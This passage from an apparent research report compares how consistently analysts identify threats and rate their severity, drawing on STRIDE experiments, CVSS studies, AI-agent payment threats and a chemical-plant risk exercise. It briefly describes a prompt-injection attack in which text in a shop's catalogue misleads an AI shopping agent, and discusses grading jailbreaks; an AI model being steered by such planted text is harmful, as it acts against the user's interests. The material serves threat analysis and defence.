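By contrast, the two graders, who marked the reports independently, disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats the ten teams reported. They agreed partly because they had decided together beforehand which catalogue entries applied. Even so, it is much easier to agree on whether a listed threat is valid than to come up with the same list.

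*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) tested whether it matters which version of the STRIDE method analysts use. In one version, analysts examine each element of the system diagram by itself. In the other, they examine interactions between elements, such as a sensor sending a reading to a control unit. Forty-five master's students, nearly all working in pairs, had about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system. Each of the 22 teams found between zero and ten correct threats.

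Teams that examined interactions found slightly more correct threats on average (5.9) than teams that examined single elements (5.3). The original experiment, which had 110 students in larger teams, had the opposite result, with averages of 14.3 for single elements and 11.6 for interactions. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the reversal is weak evidence about which version is better. Results varied more between teams using the same version, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.0 threats, than between the two versions, whose averages differed by 0.6.

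Some of that spread came from careless reporting. Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as wrong if the team had not described it, and one team had 63 wrong entries. They concluded that two teams had not understood the task. Professionals would presumably avoid such mistakes, so the spread among these students probably overstates how much trained analysts differ.

### Two expert teams in the automotive industry

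*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports a smaller experiment with professionals. Seven people from the automotive industry, six experienced and one a trainee, analysed a mobile app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. They had three hours of training and then up to six hours to do the analysis. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, and the other four used an extended version that Tuma and colleagues had helped develop. Users of the extended version first decide what most needs protecting and then look only for threats to that.

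The STRIDE team found 12 correct threats and the extended STRIDE team found 13. Six were on both lists, so the teams found 19 different ones in total and the overlap was 6/19, or 0.32.

| Priority of threat | STRIDE team | Extended STRIDE team | Found by both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| All | 12 | 13 | 6 | 0.32 |

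The overlap is an imperfect measure of reproducibility because the teams used different methods, one of which is designed to leave out minor threats. The paper is also inconsistent about how many threats only the extended STRIDE team found. Its results table implies seven, the number used above, but its text gives five, leaving out two low-priority threats. With five, the overlap would be 6/17, or 0.35.

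The overlap depends more on how vague entries are counted. The STRIDE team wrote down 27 threats, and Tuma and colleagues set 15 aside because the team had described neither a realistic attack nor a weakness. One read "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked," a threat the other team had described in detail. If one of the 15 counts as a match for a high-priority threat on the other list, as the paper suggests it could, the overlap rises to 7/19 (0.37). If all 15 count as threats found, the overlap falls to 7/33 (0.21).

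The overlap between two lists can also be used to estimate how many threats both teams missed. Ecologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose they catch 12 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 13, and six have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, about 6/13 of all the fish in the lake have marks. Since 12 fish are marked, the total is about 12 × 13/6, or 26. For the two automotive teams, the same calculation gives a total of 26 threats. They found 19 between them, so there would be about seven that neither team found.

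A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate to 25, with a 95% range that extends to about 34. The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that a threat found by one team is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second team. That is doubtful here, for two reasons that push the estimate in opposite directions:

- Some threats are more obvious than others. If the six shared threats were so obvious that any team would list them, the teams had nothing in common on the harder ones, and the true total could be far above 26.
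- The methods sent the teams to different places. That reduces the overlap even if few threats remain undiscovered, so the true total could be below 26.

For high-priority threats, the estimate is eight (4 × 8/4), and the extended STRIDE team had found all eight. For low-priority threats, the estimate is 12, of which the two teams had found eight. The teams may have missed only low-priority threats, but the numbers are too small for much confidence.

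### Why the lists differ

Tuma and colleagues recorded the sessions, so they could see why one team listed a threat and the other didn't. Six correct threats appeared only on the STRIDE team's list. The extended STRIDE team had skipped three of them because its method excluded those parts of the system, and had considered the other three but judged the attacks infeasible. It had also discussed and rejected eight of the 15 vague entries. So the team had considered and dismissed 11 of the threats missing from its list.

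The STRIDE team dismissed threats too. It wrote "Repudiation is not a problem" at a point where the other team found a valid attack. Tuma and colleagues suggest that the STRIDE team may not have discussed feasibility for long enough, or may have overlooked some attacks. Readers of a threat model can't tell a rejected threat from a forgotten one unless the analysts record what they rejected and why. The distinction matters because analysts can debate a rejection, but someone else has to think of a threat they forgot.

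Assumptions about the system have a similar effect. One student team in the newspaper study assumed that the system had unlimited storage, which ruled out some denial-of-service attacks. Another assumed that other systems shared the storage, which created more ways for information to leak. Scandariato and colleagues accepted both assumptions because the teams had documented and justified them. Two teams can therefore produce different lists of threats that are both correct given their assumptions. But assumptions are easy to lose. In the automotive study, the STRIDE team agreed on several and did not write them down.

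Analysts also use assumptions to save work. *There are rabbit holes I want to go down* (Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier study by Van Landuyt and Joosen found that people using STRIDE made assumptions mainly to exclude threats. Anthropic made this kind of assumption when it left insiders out of its ASL-3 security standard, although it published its reasons.

The experts' backgrounds affect where they look for threats. Thompson and colleagues interviewed 12 specialists in medical device security, most of whom had at least a decade of experience. Each specialist examined two of three fictional devices: an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer. The researchers prescribed no method. An expert who knew implanted devices well immediately worried about weak encryption on the insulin pump's Bluetooth link. Another, who knew nothing about surgical robots,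 looked for open network ports because they had learned that manufacturers tend to leave some open for software updates.

The experts also varied their procedure. In 11 of the 24 analyses they mixed several approaches or followed no discernible order, for example by going through the components one at a time until one reminded them of a critical use of the device. Six of the 12 experts approached their second device differently from their first. All said they worked in this ad hoc way in their jobs, and one complained that formal threat modelling kept them from pursuing promising ideas. This flexibility may help experts find unusual threats, but it makes their analyses harder to reproduce. Thompson and colleagues did not measure either effect.

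Comparing lists of threats can also exaggerate disagreement. Only five of the 12 experts mentioned elevation of privilege, but all 12 proposed controls on what each user may do, the usual defence against it.

Finally, analysts have no clear way to tell when their threat model is complete. None of the 12 experts went back to look for gaps in theirs. The students in the newspaper study missed nearly two-thirds of the threats and did not seem to realise how many they had missed. Teams whose members rated finding threats as harder tended to find more of them. Scandariato and colleagues suggest that being aware of the difficulty may lead to better results, though finding many threats could also make the task feel harder.

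### Consistency against coverage

If analysts differ for these reasons, a better procedure might bring them closer together. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that works for the US Department of Defense, tested this with more than 250 people, from beginners to professionals. Teams analysed a drone system and an aircraft maintenance application, using a different method for each (Shull and Mead, 2016, *Cyber Threat Modeling*). The institute tested STRIDE and two methods that rely less on checklists.

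Security Cards is a deck for brainstorming about an attacker's motives, resources and methods, and the harm an attack could do to people. With Persona non Grata, the team invents specific attackers and works out what each would do. Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, gives the example of "Mike", a contractor who installs sewage equipment, fails to get a job with the local authority and takes revenge by releasing sewage into parks and rivers. The example is based on a real case in Australia.

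| Method | Number of teams | Range of threats found | Consistency between teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Few false alarms, but results depended on the team's background | Low |
| Security Cards | 23 | Almost every type, with many false alarms | Low |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | A narrow subset, with few false alarms | Highest |

No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. Teams using Security Cards together found all but a few types of threat, but each team found only some of them, and which ones varied a great deal between teams. Teams using Persona non Grata reported and missed much the same threats as one another. Shull and Mead present the choice between methods as a trade-off between coverage and consistency, and wanted other researchers to replicate the study before anyone made strong claims.

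The STRIDE result is the most surprising because STRIDE is the strictest of the three. A possible explanation is that it standardises the order in which analysts search for threats and the names they use for them, but leaves them to decide whether an attack is realistic, which the automotive teams often disagreed about. A procedure can therefore look rigorous without making its results more reproducible.

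Persona non Grata has the opposite weakness. Critics argue that it can mislead analysts. For example, a team that imagines an attack by a foreign government may concentrate on sophisticated techniques and forget that a government could start with a much simpler way in. If every team makes that mistake, their lists will agree, and a researcher who scored methods by consistency alone would rate the method as successful.

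Disagreement between analysts can be useful, because an organisation can pool their lists and cover more threats. The two automotive teams' combined lists contained 19 threats, about 50% more than either team found alone. Pooling should also make the final result more reproducible. The table below shows what would happen if each team independently found 36% of the threats, as the average student team did in the newspaper study, and all threats were equally easy to find.

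| Teams in each pool | Threats the pool finds | Expected overlap between two such pools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 74% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 89% | 0.81 |

So two organisations that each pooled five teams could end up with similar lists even though the individual teams' lists had little in common. Real pools would do worse, because all five teams may miss a threat that requires rare knowledge, and teams with the same training will tend to miss the same threats. The gain from pooling depends on how much the teams differ, so five people from one department are a poor substitute for five separate teams.

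A pooled list also includes each analyst's mistakes. Student teams in the newspaper study reported about five wrong threats each, so combining five teams' lists could produce as many as 25. Someone has to prune the combined list, which requires the same feasibility judgments on which the analysts disagreed. Murray and colleagues faced this problem on a larger scale when they narrowed down their cyber scenarios. Two organisations could prune nearly identical pools into different threat models.

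The Software Engineering Institute tried to get both coverage and consistency. In one project, 108 students in small teams invented attackers for a drone system, and researchers worked out a procedure for merging the results into new personas. Mead acknowledges that they presented only one merged example and did not evaluate it quantitatively. The institute then designed a hybrid method, in which people brainstorm with Security Cards, drop attackers who are unlikely or have no realistic means of attack, and write up the rest in a standard form. Mead (2021) reports that the researchers tried it on a real, medium-sized project, but tailored it to the project managers' interests and could not draw general conclusions. Whether the hybrid is more consistent than the methods it combines is still unknown.

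### What carries over to frontier AI

The percentages do not apply to frontier AI threat models. A student with two hours and an unfamiliar method works under very different conditions from a developer's specialists, who can spend months on a threat model and consult outside experts. Developers also set out to consider only severe harms, which may make agreement easier. The two automotive teams had an overlap of 0.50 on high-priority threats and 0.25 on low-priority ones, although this comparison involves only eight threats of each kind.

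In other ways the developers' task is harder. Analysts using STRIDE have a diagram of a bounded system and a catalogue of known attacks. The threats from a general-purpose AI model depend on what people might do with it, which nobody can diagram. For cyberattacks, MITRE ATT&CK helps analysts identify the steps, but they still have to decide which attackers and targets to consider. If lists of threats vary this much when the method supplies most of the structure, there is little reason to expect analysts without that structure to produce similar lists.

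Scandariato and colleagues could calculate that students had missed 64% of the threats because they had a catalogue to check against. A frontier AI developer has no such catalogue, so it cannot calculate what share of the dangers it has found. Capture-recapture could in principle provide an estimate from the overlap between independent lists, but the published frameworks are unsuitable because developers read one another's work. This increases the overlap between their lists and would make the estimate of missed threats too low. A developer would need at least two teams that had not seen each other's lists.

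The causes of disagreement carry over to frontier AI better than the numbers do. Analysts of frontier AI also have to set a scope, make assumptions about safeguards and attackers, draw on their own experience and decide when to stop. The pattern of agreement looks similar too. All 12 medical device experts raised the availability and integrity of the device, much as most AI developers list biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the specific attacks the experts described depended on what they had seen before. When an expert got stuck, the interviewers suggested weak points that other experts had identified, which may explain some of the broad agreement.

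Many developers' thresholds also describe a particular attacker, such as a person with a basic science education who wants to make a biological weapon. This approach resembles Persona non Grata and may have the same advantages and drawbacks. Evaluators who all have that person in mind will probably think of similar pathways and tests, but they may all overlook a well-funded group that hires scientists, or an attack that requires no single dangerous skill.

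The US Food and Drug Administration asks medical device manufacturers to consider harm to many patients at once, for example if an attacker broke into the cloud service behind every insulin pump of one brand. Only two of the 12 experts in the medical device study brought this up. Developers who look for catastrophes are less likely to forget a single attack with many victims, but they could overlook harm that builds up through many small attacks, as in the ransomware example.

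## Severity ratings of the same threat by different assessors

Analysts working from the same list of threats still have to decide how serious each one is. Researchers can study that judgment separately by having several people rate the same threat description and comparing their ratings. Much of the evidence comes from software security, where assessors have used a common scoring system for about two decades.

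### How a CVSS score is built

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the assessor fills in eight metrics, and a fixed formula converts them into the score.

| Metric | What the assessor decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must get | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low, high |
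| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
| User Interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None, required |
| Scope | Whether the damage spreads beyond the security boundary of the flawed component | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (three metrics) | How much harm the attack does to each | None, low, high |

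Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or more as Critical. Companies use the bands to decide which flaws to fix first.

Suppose a flaw in a PDF reader lets a malicious document take over the computer. Two assessors agree that the attack is simple, that the attacker needs no prior access, that the victim has to open the file, and that the harm is high in all three respects. They could still disagree about the Attack Vector, because the file arrives by email but the flaw is in a program on the victim's own machine. They could also disagree about Scope. The formula then gives four possible scores:

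| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 7.8 (High) | 8.6 (High) |
| Network | 8.8 (High) | 9.6 (Critical) |

Either disagreement alone leaves the flaw in the High band, but both together can make it Critical. Assessors who enter the same metrics into the formula always get the same score, but they still have to agree on the metrics.

### How consistently people apply it

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience. Each rated four flaws from written descriptions. The study focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope because experienced assessors had said that these cause disagreements. The results therefore reflect some of CVSS's weak points and may be worse than its average performance.

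One flaw, in Adobe Acrobat, resembled the PDF example. About 60% of participants rated the attack local, as the official documentation does, and 40% rated it network. Participants also disagreed about stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious code in a web page and the code runs for everyone who visits. The documentation counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did.

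Participants agreed least on Scope of the three metrics. For each of the five flaws whose Scope ratings the researchers compared, about 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% "changed". One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." The split hardly varied between flaws, so the answers probably reflected how each person understood the metric more than the flaws themselves.

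Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band. That figure is high partly because each participant had two ratings that could change. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. Of these, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants had not become noticeably stricter or more lenient, and they seem to have been unsure both times. If people match their own earlier ratings only about six times in ten, they are unlikely to match a colleague's much more often.

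Two of the four flaws in the repeat survey were minor weaknesses, such as a web server that reveals its version number, and some participants thought CVSS should not cover such weaknesses. Leaving these two out makes almost no difference, as 42% of the ratings for the other two flaws changed.

Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on accuracy. Participants who said they consulted the documentation while scoring did better, but 30% had never read it. Although CVSS divides the judgment into separate metrics, a few participants worked backwards from the score they wanted. One admitted choosing "physical" as the Attack Vector for a weakness just to get a Low rating.

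The participants rated alone, but 55% of them always or often have colleagues review their scores at work. Published scores may therefore be more consistent than those in the study.

### Why official sources disagree

Published scores still differ. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared scores from the US National Vulnerability Database with those from the organisations that register flaws, such as Microsoft. Of about 44,000 flaws that both the database and one of these organisations had scored, 61% had different scores. For 73% of the organisations, the median flaw differed from the database's version on at least one metric. The share falls to 48% if all flaws the database left unscored are counted as agreement.

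Zhang and colleagues showed their results to staff at the database, six of the organisations and seven other experts, and grouped the explanations into eight causes. Several have little to do with poor judgment:

- A software maker may know details that it has not published. Staff at the database may then have to assume the worst case.
- Assessors may be describing different situations. If one version of Linux turns on a protective feature by default, its maker can correctly give a flaw a lower score than the original developer does.
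- A flaw may allow two attacks, one difficult and one easy, and assessors differ over which to score. Analysts face the same choice when they pick a pathway for a threat model.

The other causes include clerical errors and ambiguities in the standard itself.

Assessors can agree on a severity band while disagreeing about the metrics behind it. Zhang and colleagues compared five assessments of a flaw in runC, a program that runs other software in isolated containers. The assessments came from the database, three Linux companies and two analysts who had carried out the attack themselves, and they contained four different sets of metrics. The analysts said that the attacker needs high privileges, because the attack requires administrator rights inside the container. The database and the companies all said low or none. The formula still gives all five assessments scores between 7.5 and 8.6, which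 are in the High band, so a comparison of the bands alone would show perfect agreement.

The disagreement rate was 16% for flaws from February 2025 to March 2026, down from 48%. The share of descriptions with ten words or fewer also fell, from over 20% to 2.4%, which fits the view that missing information caused much of the disagreement. But the disagreement rate counts a missing score from the database as agreement, so it would also fall if the database scored fewer flaws itself.

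### Three studies of AI systems

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement. The team listed 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents shop and pay on people's behalf. They scored each threat by averaging its CVSS score with the sum of ten factors specific to AI agents, such as autonomy and use of tools, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. They then took off 3%, because the attacks had worked in demonstrations but not yet against real deployments. In one attack, text in a shop's catalogue misleads the agent before the user approves the purchase. This attack has a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor total of 6.5, which gives 7.2, just inside the High band.

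One person rated the whole catalogue. Eight others then each rated 15 threats after two practice examples, and their ratings produced the original severity band in 111 of 120 cases. The result is more convincing because the raters filled in only the metrics and factors, and the researchers calculated the bands. The raters therefore couldn't aim for a particular band as easily as the CVSS user who wanted a Low rating.

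However, two raters can disagree about several factors and still agree on the band, especially if their differences cancel out. Changing one of the ten factors from absent to fully present moves the score by only about half a point, and the Medium band is three points wide. Aviv and colleagues made the test harder by including threats close to the High threshold.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, two assessors used a scale from 0 to 3 to rate security measures rather than threats, with 15 measures in each of two open-source AI projects. Their scores were within one level of each other in 96.7% of cases, but about 68% would be expected by chance, given how often the assessors used each score.

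Even a one-level difference can matter because, under the framework's rules, a zero for a control that a core defence requires is enough to give an attack the worst possible feasibility rating. Seven of the 12 disagreements were between zero and a higher score. The assessors tended to disagree when a project's documentation described a practice, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, but no file showed that anyone enforced it. Neither assessor was consistently stricter. The second gave the higher score in seven cases and the first did in five.

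The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* differed consistently. After a 90-minute session practising and discussing their differences, they used a written rubric to rate 360 chatbot answers about mental health on eight qualities. Even so, the intraclass correlation was only 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood, both below the 0.27 for all eight qualities together.

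The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether the chatbot had been clear about its limits. One gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5, because this psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and few answers did. Another was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that this second psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2.

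The psychiatrists also hardly distinguished severity from likelihood. Their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.91. Threat models often multiply severity by likelihood. If both numbers come from one overall impression of danger, multiplying them counts that impression twice.

### Why agreement varies so much

| Study | Raters | Preparation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wunder and colleagues | 196 CVSS users | Public documentation, which 30% had never read | About 60% against 40% on Scope |
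| Aviv and colleagues | 8 | Scoring rules and two practice examples | Same band as the original in 92.5% of ratings |
| *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* | 2 | Written rubric and a list of permitted evidence | Identical in 60% of cases; kappa 0.58 (linear) or 0.73 (quadratic) |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | 3 psychiatrists | Written rubric and a 90-minute practice session | Intraclass correlation 0.27 |

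Rubrics and practice don't guarantee agreement, since the psychiatrists had both and still disagreed. They may well be necessary, given how CVSS users fared without reading the documentation, but none of these studies compared raters with and without them.

The contrast comes partly from the choice of statistic. On severity of harm, the psychiatrists' scores deviated from their average by about half a point, slightly more than three scores of 4, 5 and 5 would. Their scores might have looked fairly consistent by the security assessment's "within one level" standard. The intraclass correlation was low partly because their scores for different answers were also close together.

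Measures of agreement can differ even on the same data. Aviv and colleagues calculated two measures that correct for chance agreement, and got 0.98 for Gwet's AC2 and 0.80 for Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha, like kappa, is lower when most ratings fall into the same few bands. Alpha's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98, so 25 threats were too few to establish how good the agreement was. Both measures also gave substantial credit for ratings that were close but not identical.

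The order of the options can have a similar effect. In the CVSS survey, participants split roughly 60% to 30% between "network" and "adjacent network" for one flaw, and 60% to 40% between "local" and "network" for the Acrobat flaw. The agreement coefficient was 0.75 for the first flaw and 0.21 for the Acrobat flaw, mainly because "network" and "adjacent network" are next to each other on the scale.

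Other differences in ratings reflected real differences between the systems being assessed. Aviv and colleagues told their raters which of five system designs to assume for each threat, which removed a common source of disagreement between official CVSS scores. An attack that reuses a payment authorisation, for example, scores 6.3 in a system with a single shopping agent and 6.7 where several agents can use the authorisation at once. For a frontier AI model, the equivalent would be to tell every assessor who the attacker is, which safeguards are in place and what other tools the attacker has.

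The payment raters also had less to decide about what counts as harm, because their scoring rules specified, for instance, that an unauthorised payment damages the integrity of the transaction. The psychiatrists' rubric left room for different views on what a responsible chatbot should do. A stricter rubric could have settled this by requiring the chatbot to state explicitly that it is an AI. Agreement would probably have risen, but only because the rubric's writer had sided with one psychiatrist against another. High agreement on severity may therefore reflect a policy decision made before the rating began.

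A severity threshold stated in deaths or dollars, such as OpenAI's, leaves less room for differences between assessors than one worded as "significantly help". Assessors who agree that an attack would be catastrophic may still disagree about how much the model contributes to it.

These raters were all given the threats rather than having to find them. When Aviv and colleagues had an automated STRIDE tool analyse the same payment protocol, it identified only 32 of their 48 threats, and 13 of those 32 incompletely.

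### A proposed severity scale for jailbreaks

AI developers are now considering a similar scale for jailbreaks. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft framework for rating their severity, which it had worked on with partner organisations. The framework was meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale in the style of CVSS. It grades a jailbreak by the capabilities it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

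There is a practical need for a common severity scale. Gleave and co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies contest the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report to them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. There appear to be no published data yet on whether different assessors would give the same jailbreak the same grade, so the scale is only a proposal for making ratings more consistent.

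Experience with CVSS suggests where problems could arise. Assessors will need a shared baseline for judging what an attacker gains, but developers' frameworks use several different ones. They will also need a clear definition of scope, which need not match the one in CVSS. The Forum could test for these problems cheaply by having several companies and outside researchers grade the same jailbreaks separately, then publishing each component of their ratings along with the final grades.

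## Engineering teams that analysed the same industrial plant

Chemical engineers have run a stricter test than the security experiments. Several professional teams analysed the same real plant from the same documents. Each team did the full analysis, from finding the possible accidents to estimating how often each would happen and how far the harm would reach.

In the first of these exercises, from 1988 to 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 11 teams from several countries analyse an ammonia store. A large ammonia leak can drift into nearby towns as a toxic cloud. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that the teams' results differed very widely, but that the exercise could not show in enough detail why.

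Part of the plan would have helped to explain the differences in results. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the consultancy Technica intended to analyse the plant twice with its own software, SAFETI, once quickly with default settings and once in detail. A Dutch ministry would do a separate quick analysis. Comparing the two quick analyses would show how much results vary between teams using the same method, and comparing Technica's two analyses would show how much the method matters when the team stays the same.

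### How ASSURANCE worked

The Joint Research Centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory organised a follow-up called ASSURANCE, which ran from May 1998 to April 2001. The seven teams came from a consultancy, research institutes, a university and the UK's safety regulator. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) gives the full results.

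The plant was another ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised 100-tonne tanks, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a loading station for trucks. The teams read the plant's documents, visited for two days and sent in questions. The organisers shared the answers with everyone and set common assumptions where questions remained. The organisers also invented the plant's surroundings and weather to keep it anonymous, and made the population denser than it really was to make differences in the results easier to see.

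Each team then looked for hazards in its own way. Some started from an accident and worked back to its causes. Others asked what would happen if each device failed, or went through the plant area by area with a checklist. The scenarios they chose differed substantially in detail, but every team found the most important ones. They agreed more than the security teams did, although an ammonia store has a limited number of large vessels and pipes that can break. Lauridsen and colleagues also warn against applying the finding to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify the causes of a leak and the measures that would stop it.

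In the next phase, the teams quantified their own scenarios and 11 common ones, which the organisers took from one team's list. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, while the seventh counted how many independent failures it would take to cause each one. Finally, the teams repeated some of the calculations with more of the assumptions fixed.

### How far the estimates differed

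One of the widest gaps was for the rupture of a 10-inch pipe that carries ammonia between the refrigerated tank and ships. The lowest estimate was one rupture every 50 million years, and the highest was one every 2,500 years. The table shows eight of the common scenarios. Loading arms are the jointed pipes that connect a ship or truck to the store.

| Accident | Lowest estimate (per million years) | Highest estimate (per million years) | Highest divided by lowest | Same ratio with common assumptions |
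|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck loading arm breaks or disconnects | 0.15 | 3,700 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 0.02 | 400 | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 0.034 | 230 | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship loading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 | 5,800 | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 0.0015 | 0.23 | 150 | 3,100 |
| 8-inch feed pipe leaks badly | 5 | 210 | 42 | 26 |
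| One of the pressurised tanks ruptures | 0.5 | 13 | 26 | 33 |
| 4-inch pipe between storage areas breaks | 59 | 730 | 12 | 19 |

### Where the differences came from

Lauridsen and colleagues published the teams' inputs, so readers can reconstruct some of the estimates. Most teams estimated how often a pipe would rupture by multiplying its length by a rupture rate per metre and by the share of the year it is in use. The team with the lowest estimate for the 10-inch pipe assumed 100 metres of pipe, one rupture a year per 10 million metres, and 20 hours of use a year, which gives about 2 in 100 million per year. Another team assumed 900 metres, twice the rupture rate and year-round use, which gives about 2 in 10,000.

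These two estimates differ by a factor of roughly 8,000. Length accounts for a factor of 9 and the rupture rate for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 438 comes from the hours of use, which someone at the plant could have supplied.

The team with the highest estimate counted only 10 metres of the same pipe. Length alone would have put its estimate among the lowest, but the team added the chance that something would hit the pipe, which accounted for most of its result. The same thing happened with the 8-inch feed pipe, where the teams' lengths ranged from 10 to 1,000 metres and the team that counted 10 metres gave the highest estimate.

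Teams also had to use judgment when they took figures from failure databases. Two teams used the same source for the refrigerated tank, but their figures differed by a factor of 50 because one classed the tank as having a protective outer shell and the other as having full containment.

For the repeat calculations, the organisers fixed the hours of use, the number of deliveries and the length of every pipe, which they set at 10 metres. The spread for the 10-inch pipe fell from 20,000 to 6. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute some of the original disagreement to the exercise itself, because plant staff were little involved and the common scenarios were ambiguously worded. That is fair, but the teams had visited the plant and asked many questions without discovering that they were assuming different pipe lengths.

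Common assumptions did not help much with the truck loading arm. One team split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges badly. Databases covered only the first, so the team had to guess the other three, and its guesses made up most of the total. Without that team, the ratio falls from 14,000 to 40.

In Lauridsen and colleagues' table, the ratio for the ship loading arm was still 615, and the ratio for the truck's tank rose from about 150 to 3,100. They nevertheless write that the spread fell to one or two orders of magnitude (a factor of 10 to 100) in every case except the loading arm. The tank's ratio rose mainly because one team's estimate went up about 600-fold, even though that team had already been assuming the agreed number of deliveries. Nothing in the published inputs explains this increase,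 so it may be a mistake.

The teams also disagreed about how far the ammonia would spread. One reason was that they interpreted "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank in three ways:

- The tank vanishes and releases everything at once.
- The inner steel tank breaks, but the concrete wall around it holds the liquid.
- About 40% of the roof breaks.

Other disagreements reflected gaps in the science. The teams' estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate if a ship's tank spilled it onto water ranged from 8% to 60%, because researchers did not yet understand such spills well. Their estimates of how far a lethal concentration would reach in unfavourable weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

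Lauridsen and colleagues distinguish these gaps in knowledge from what they call operational uncertainty, which comes from the analyst's choices, habits and working constraints. They found that the physical processes were well understood, with few exceptions, and that scenario definitions and input assumptions were probably the most important source of uncertainty. More research into ammonia would therefore have removed only part of the disagreement.

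A team cannot easily detect this kind of uncertainty from its own analysis. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team gave an error range for its own estimates. Those ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of best estimates between teams. Each team had presumably allowed for uncertainty in its data but not for the possibility that another competent team would set up the problem differently.

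### Agreement on rank

The teams agreed more closely on how to rank the accidents by likelihood. Of the six teams that estimated frequencies, four ranked the ship loading arm accident as the most likely of the common scenarios, and five ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues say all six ranked the tank rupture last, but in their table the sixth team gave a lower frequency for the 10-inch pipe.

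Agreement was weaker in the middle. All six teams estimated eight of the common scenarios, and the average rank correlation between pairs of teams on those eight works out at 0.62, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The eight exclude the rupture of the 10-inch pipe, because one team gave no figure for it. Of the other five teams, one rated the rupture the most likely accident of all and another rated it the least likely. Including the rupture and leaving out the team that gave no figure lowers the average correlation to 0.44.

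Agreement on rank is still useful, because an operator with a limited budget could have used most of these teams' rankings to decide that the ship loading arm deserved attention before the truck's tank. *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Abrahamsson, 2002) makes a similar point about choosing between two designs. If an analyst uses the same methods and assumptions for both, many of the errors affect them equally, so the comparison can be sound even when both totals are wrong.

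The seventh team judged likelihood by the number of independent failures an accident would require, and its ranking was almost the reverse of the other teams'. It placed the rupture of a truck's tank, which needed only one or two failures, among the most likely accidents, and the ship loading arm, which needed four, among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that an analyst learns little from counting barriers without also judging how good each one is. The same objection applies to an AI developer that lists its layers of safeguards without estimating how often each one fails.

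### What the spread did to land-use decisions

European authorities use these analyses to decide how close to a plant people may live. Some countries, such as France, base the decision on how far the worst accidents would reach. The teams' estimates of how far a lethal concentration would extend from a ruptured pressurised tank ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres, so the largest zone covers about 44 times as much land as the smallest.

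Dutch planners look at risk instead, and draw a line where a person who never left the spot would have a one-in-a-million chance each year of being killed by an accident at the plant. The five teams with comparable results put this line at average distances of 820 to 1,676 metres from the plant. This factor of two is small compared with the ratios in the table. The calculation adds up the risk from many accidents, so a team's high and low estimates can partly offset each other, and even a frequent accident can kill only within a limited distance. The spread depends on the risk level chosen, however, and at one in 100,000 a year the distances differed by a factor of about ten, from 125 to 1,310 metres.

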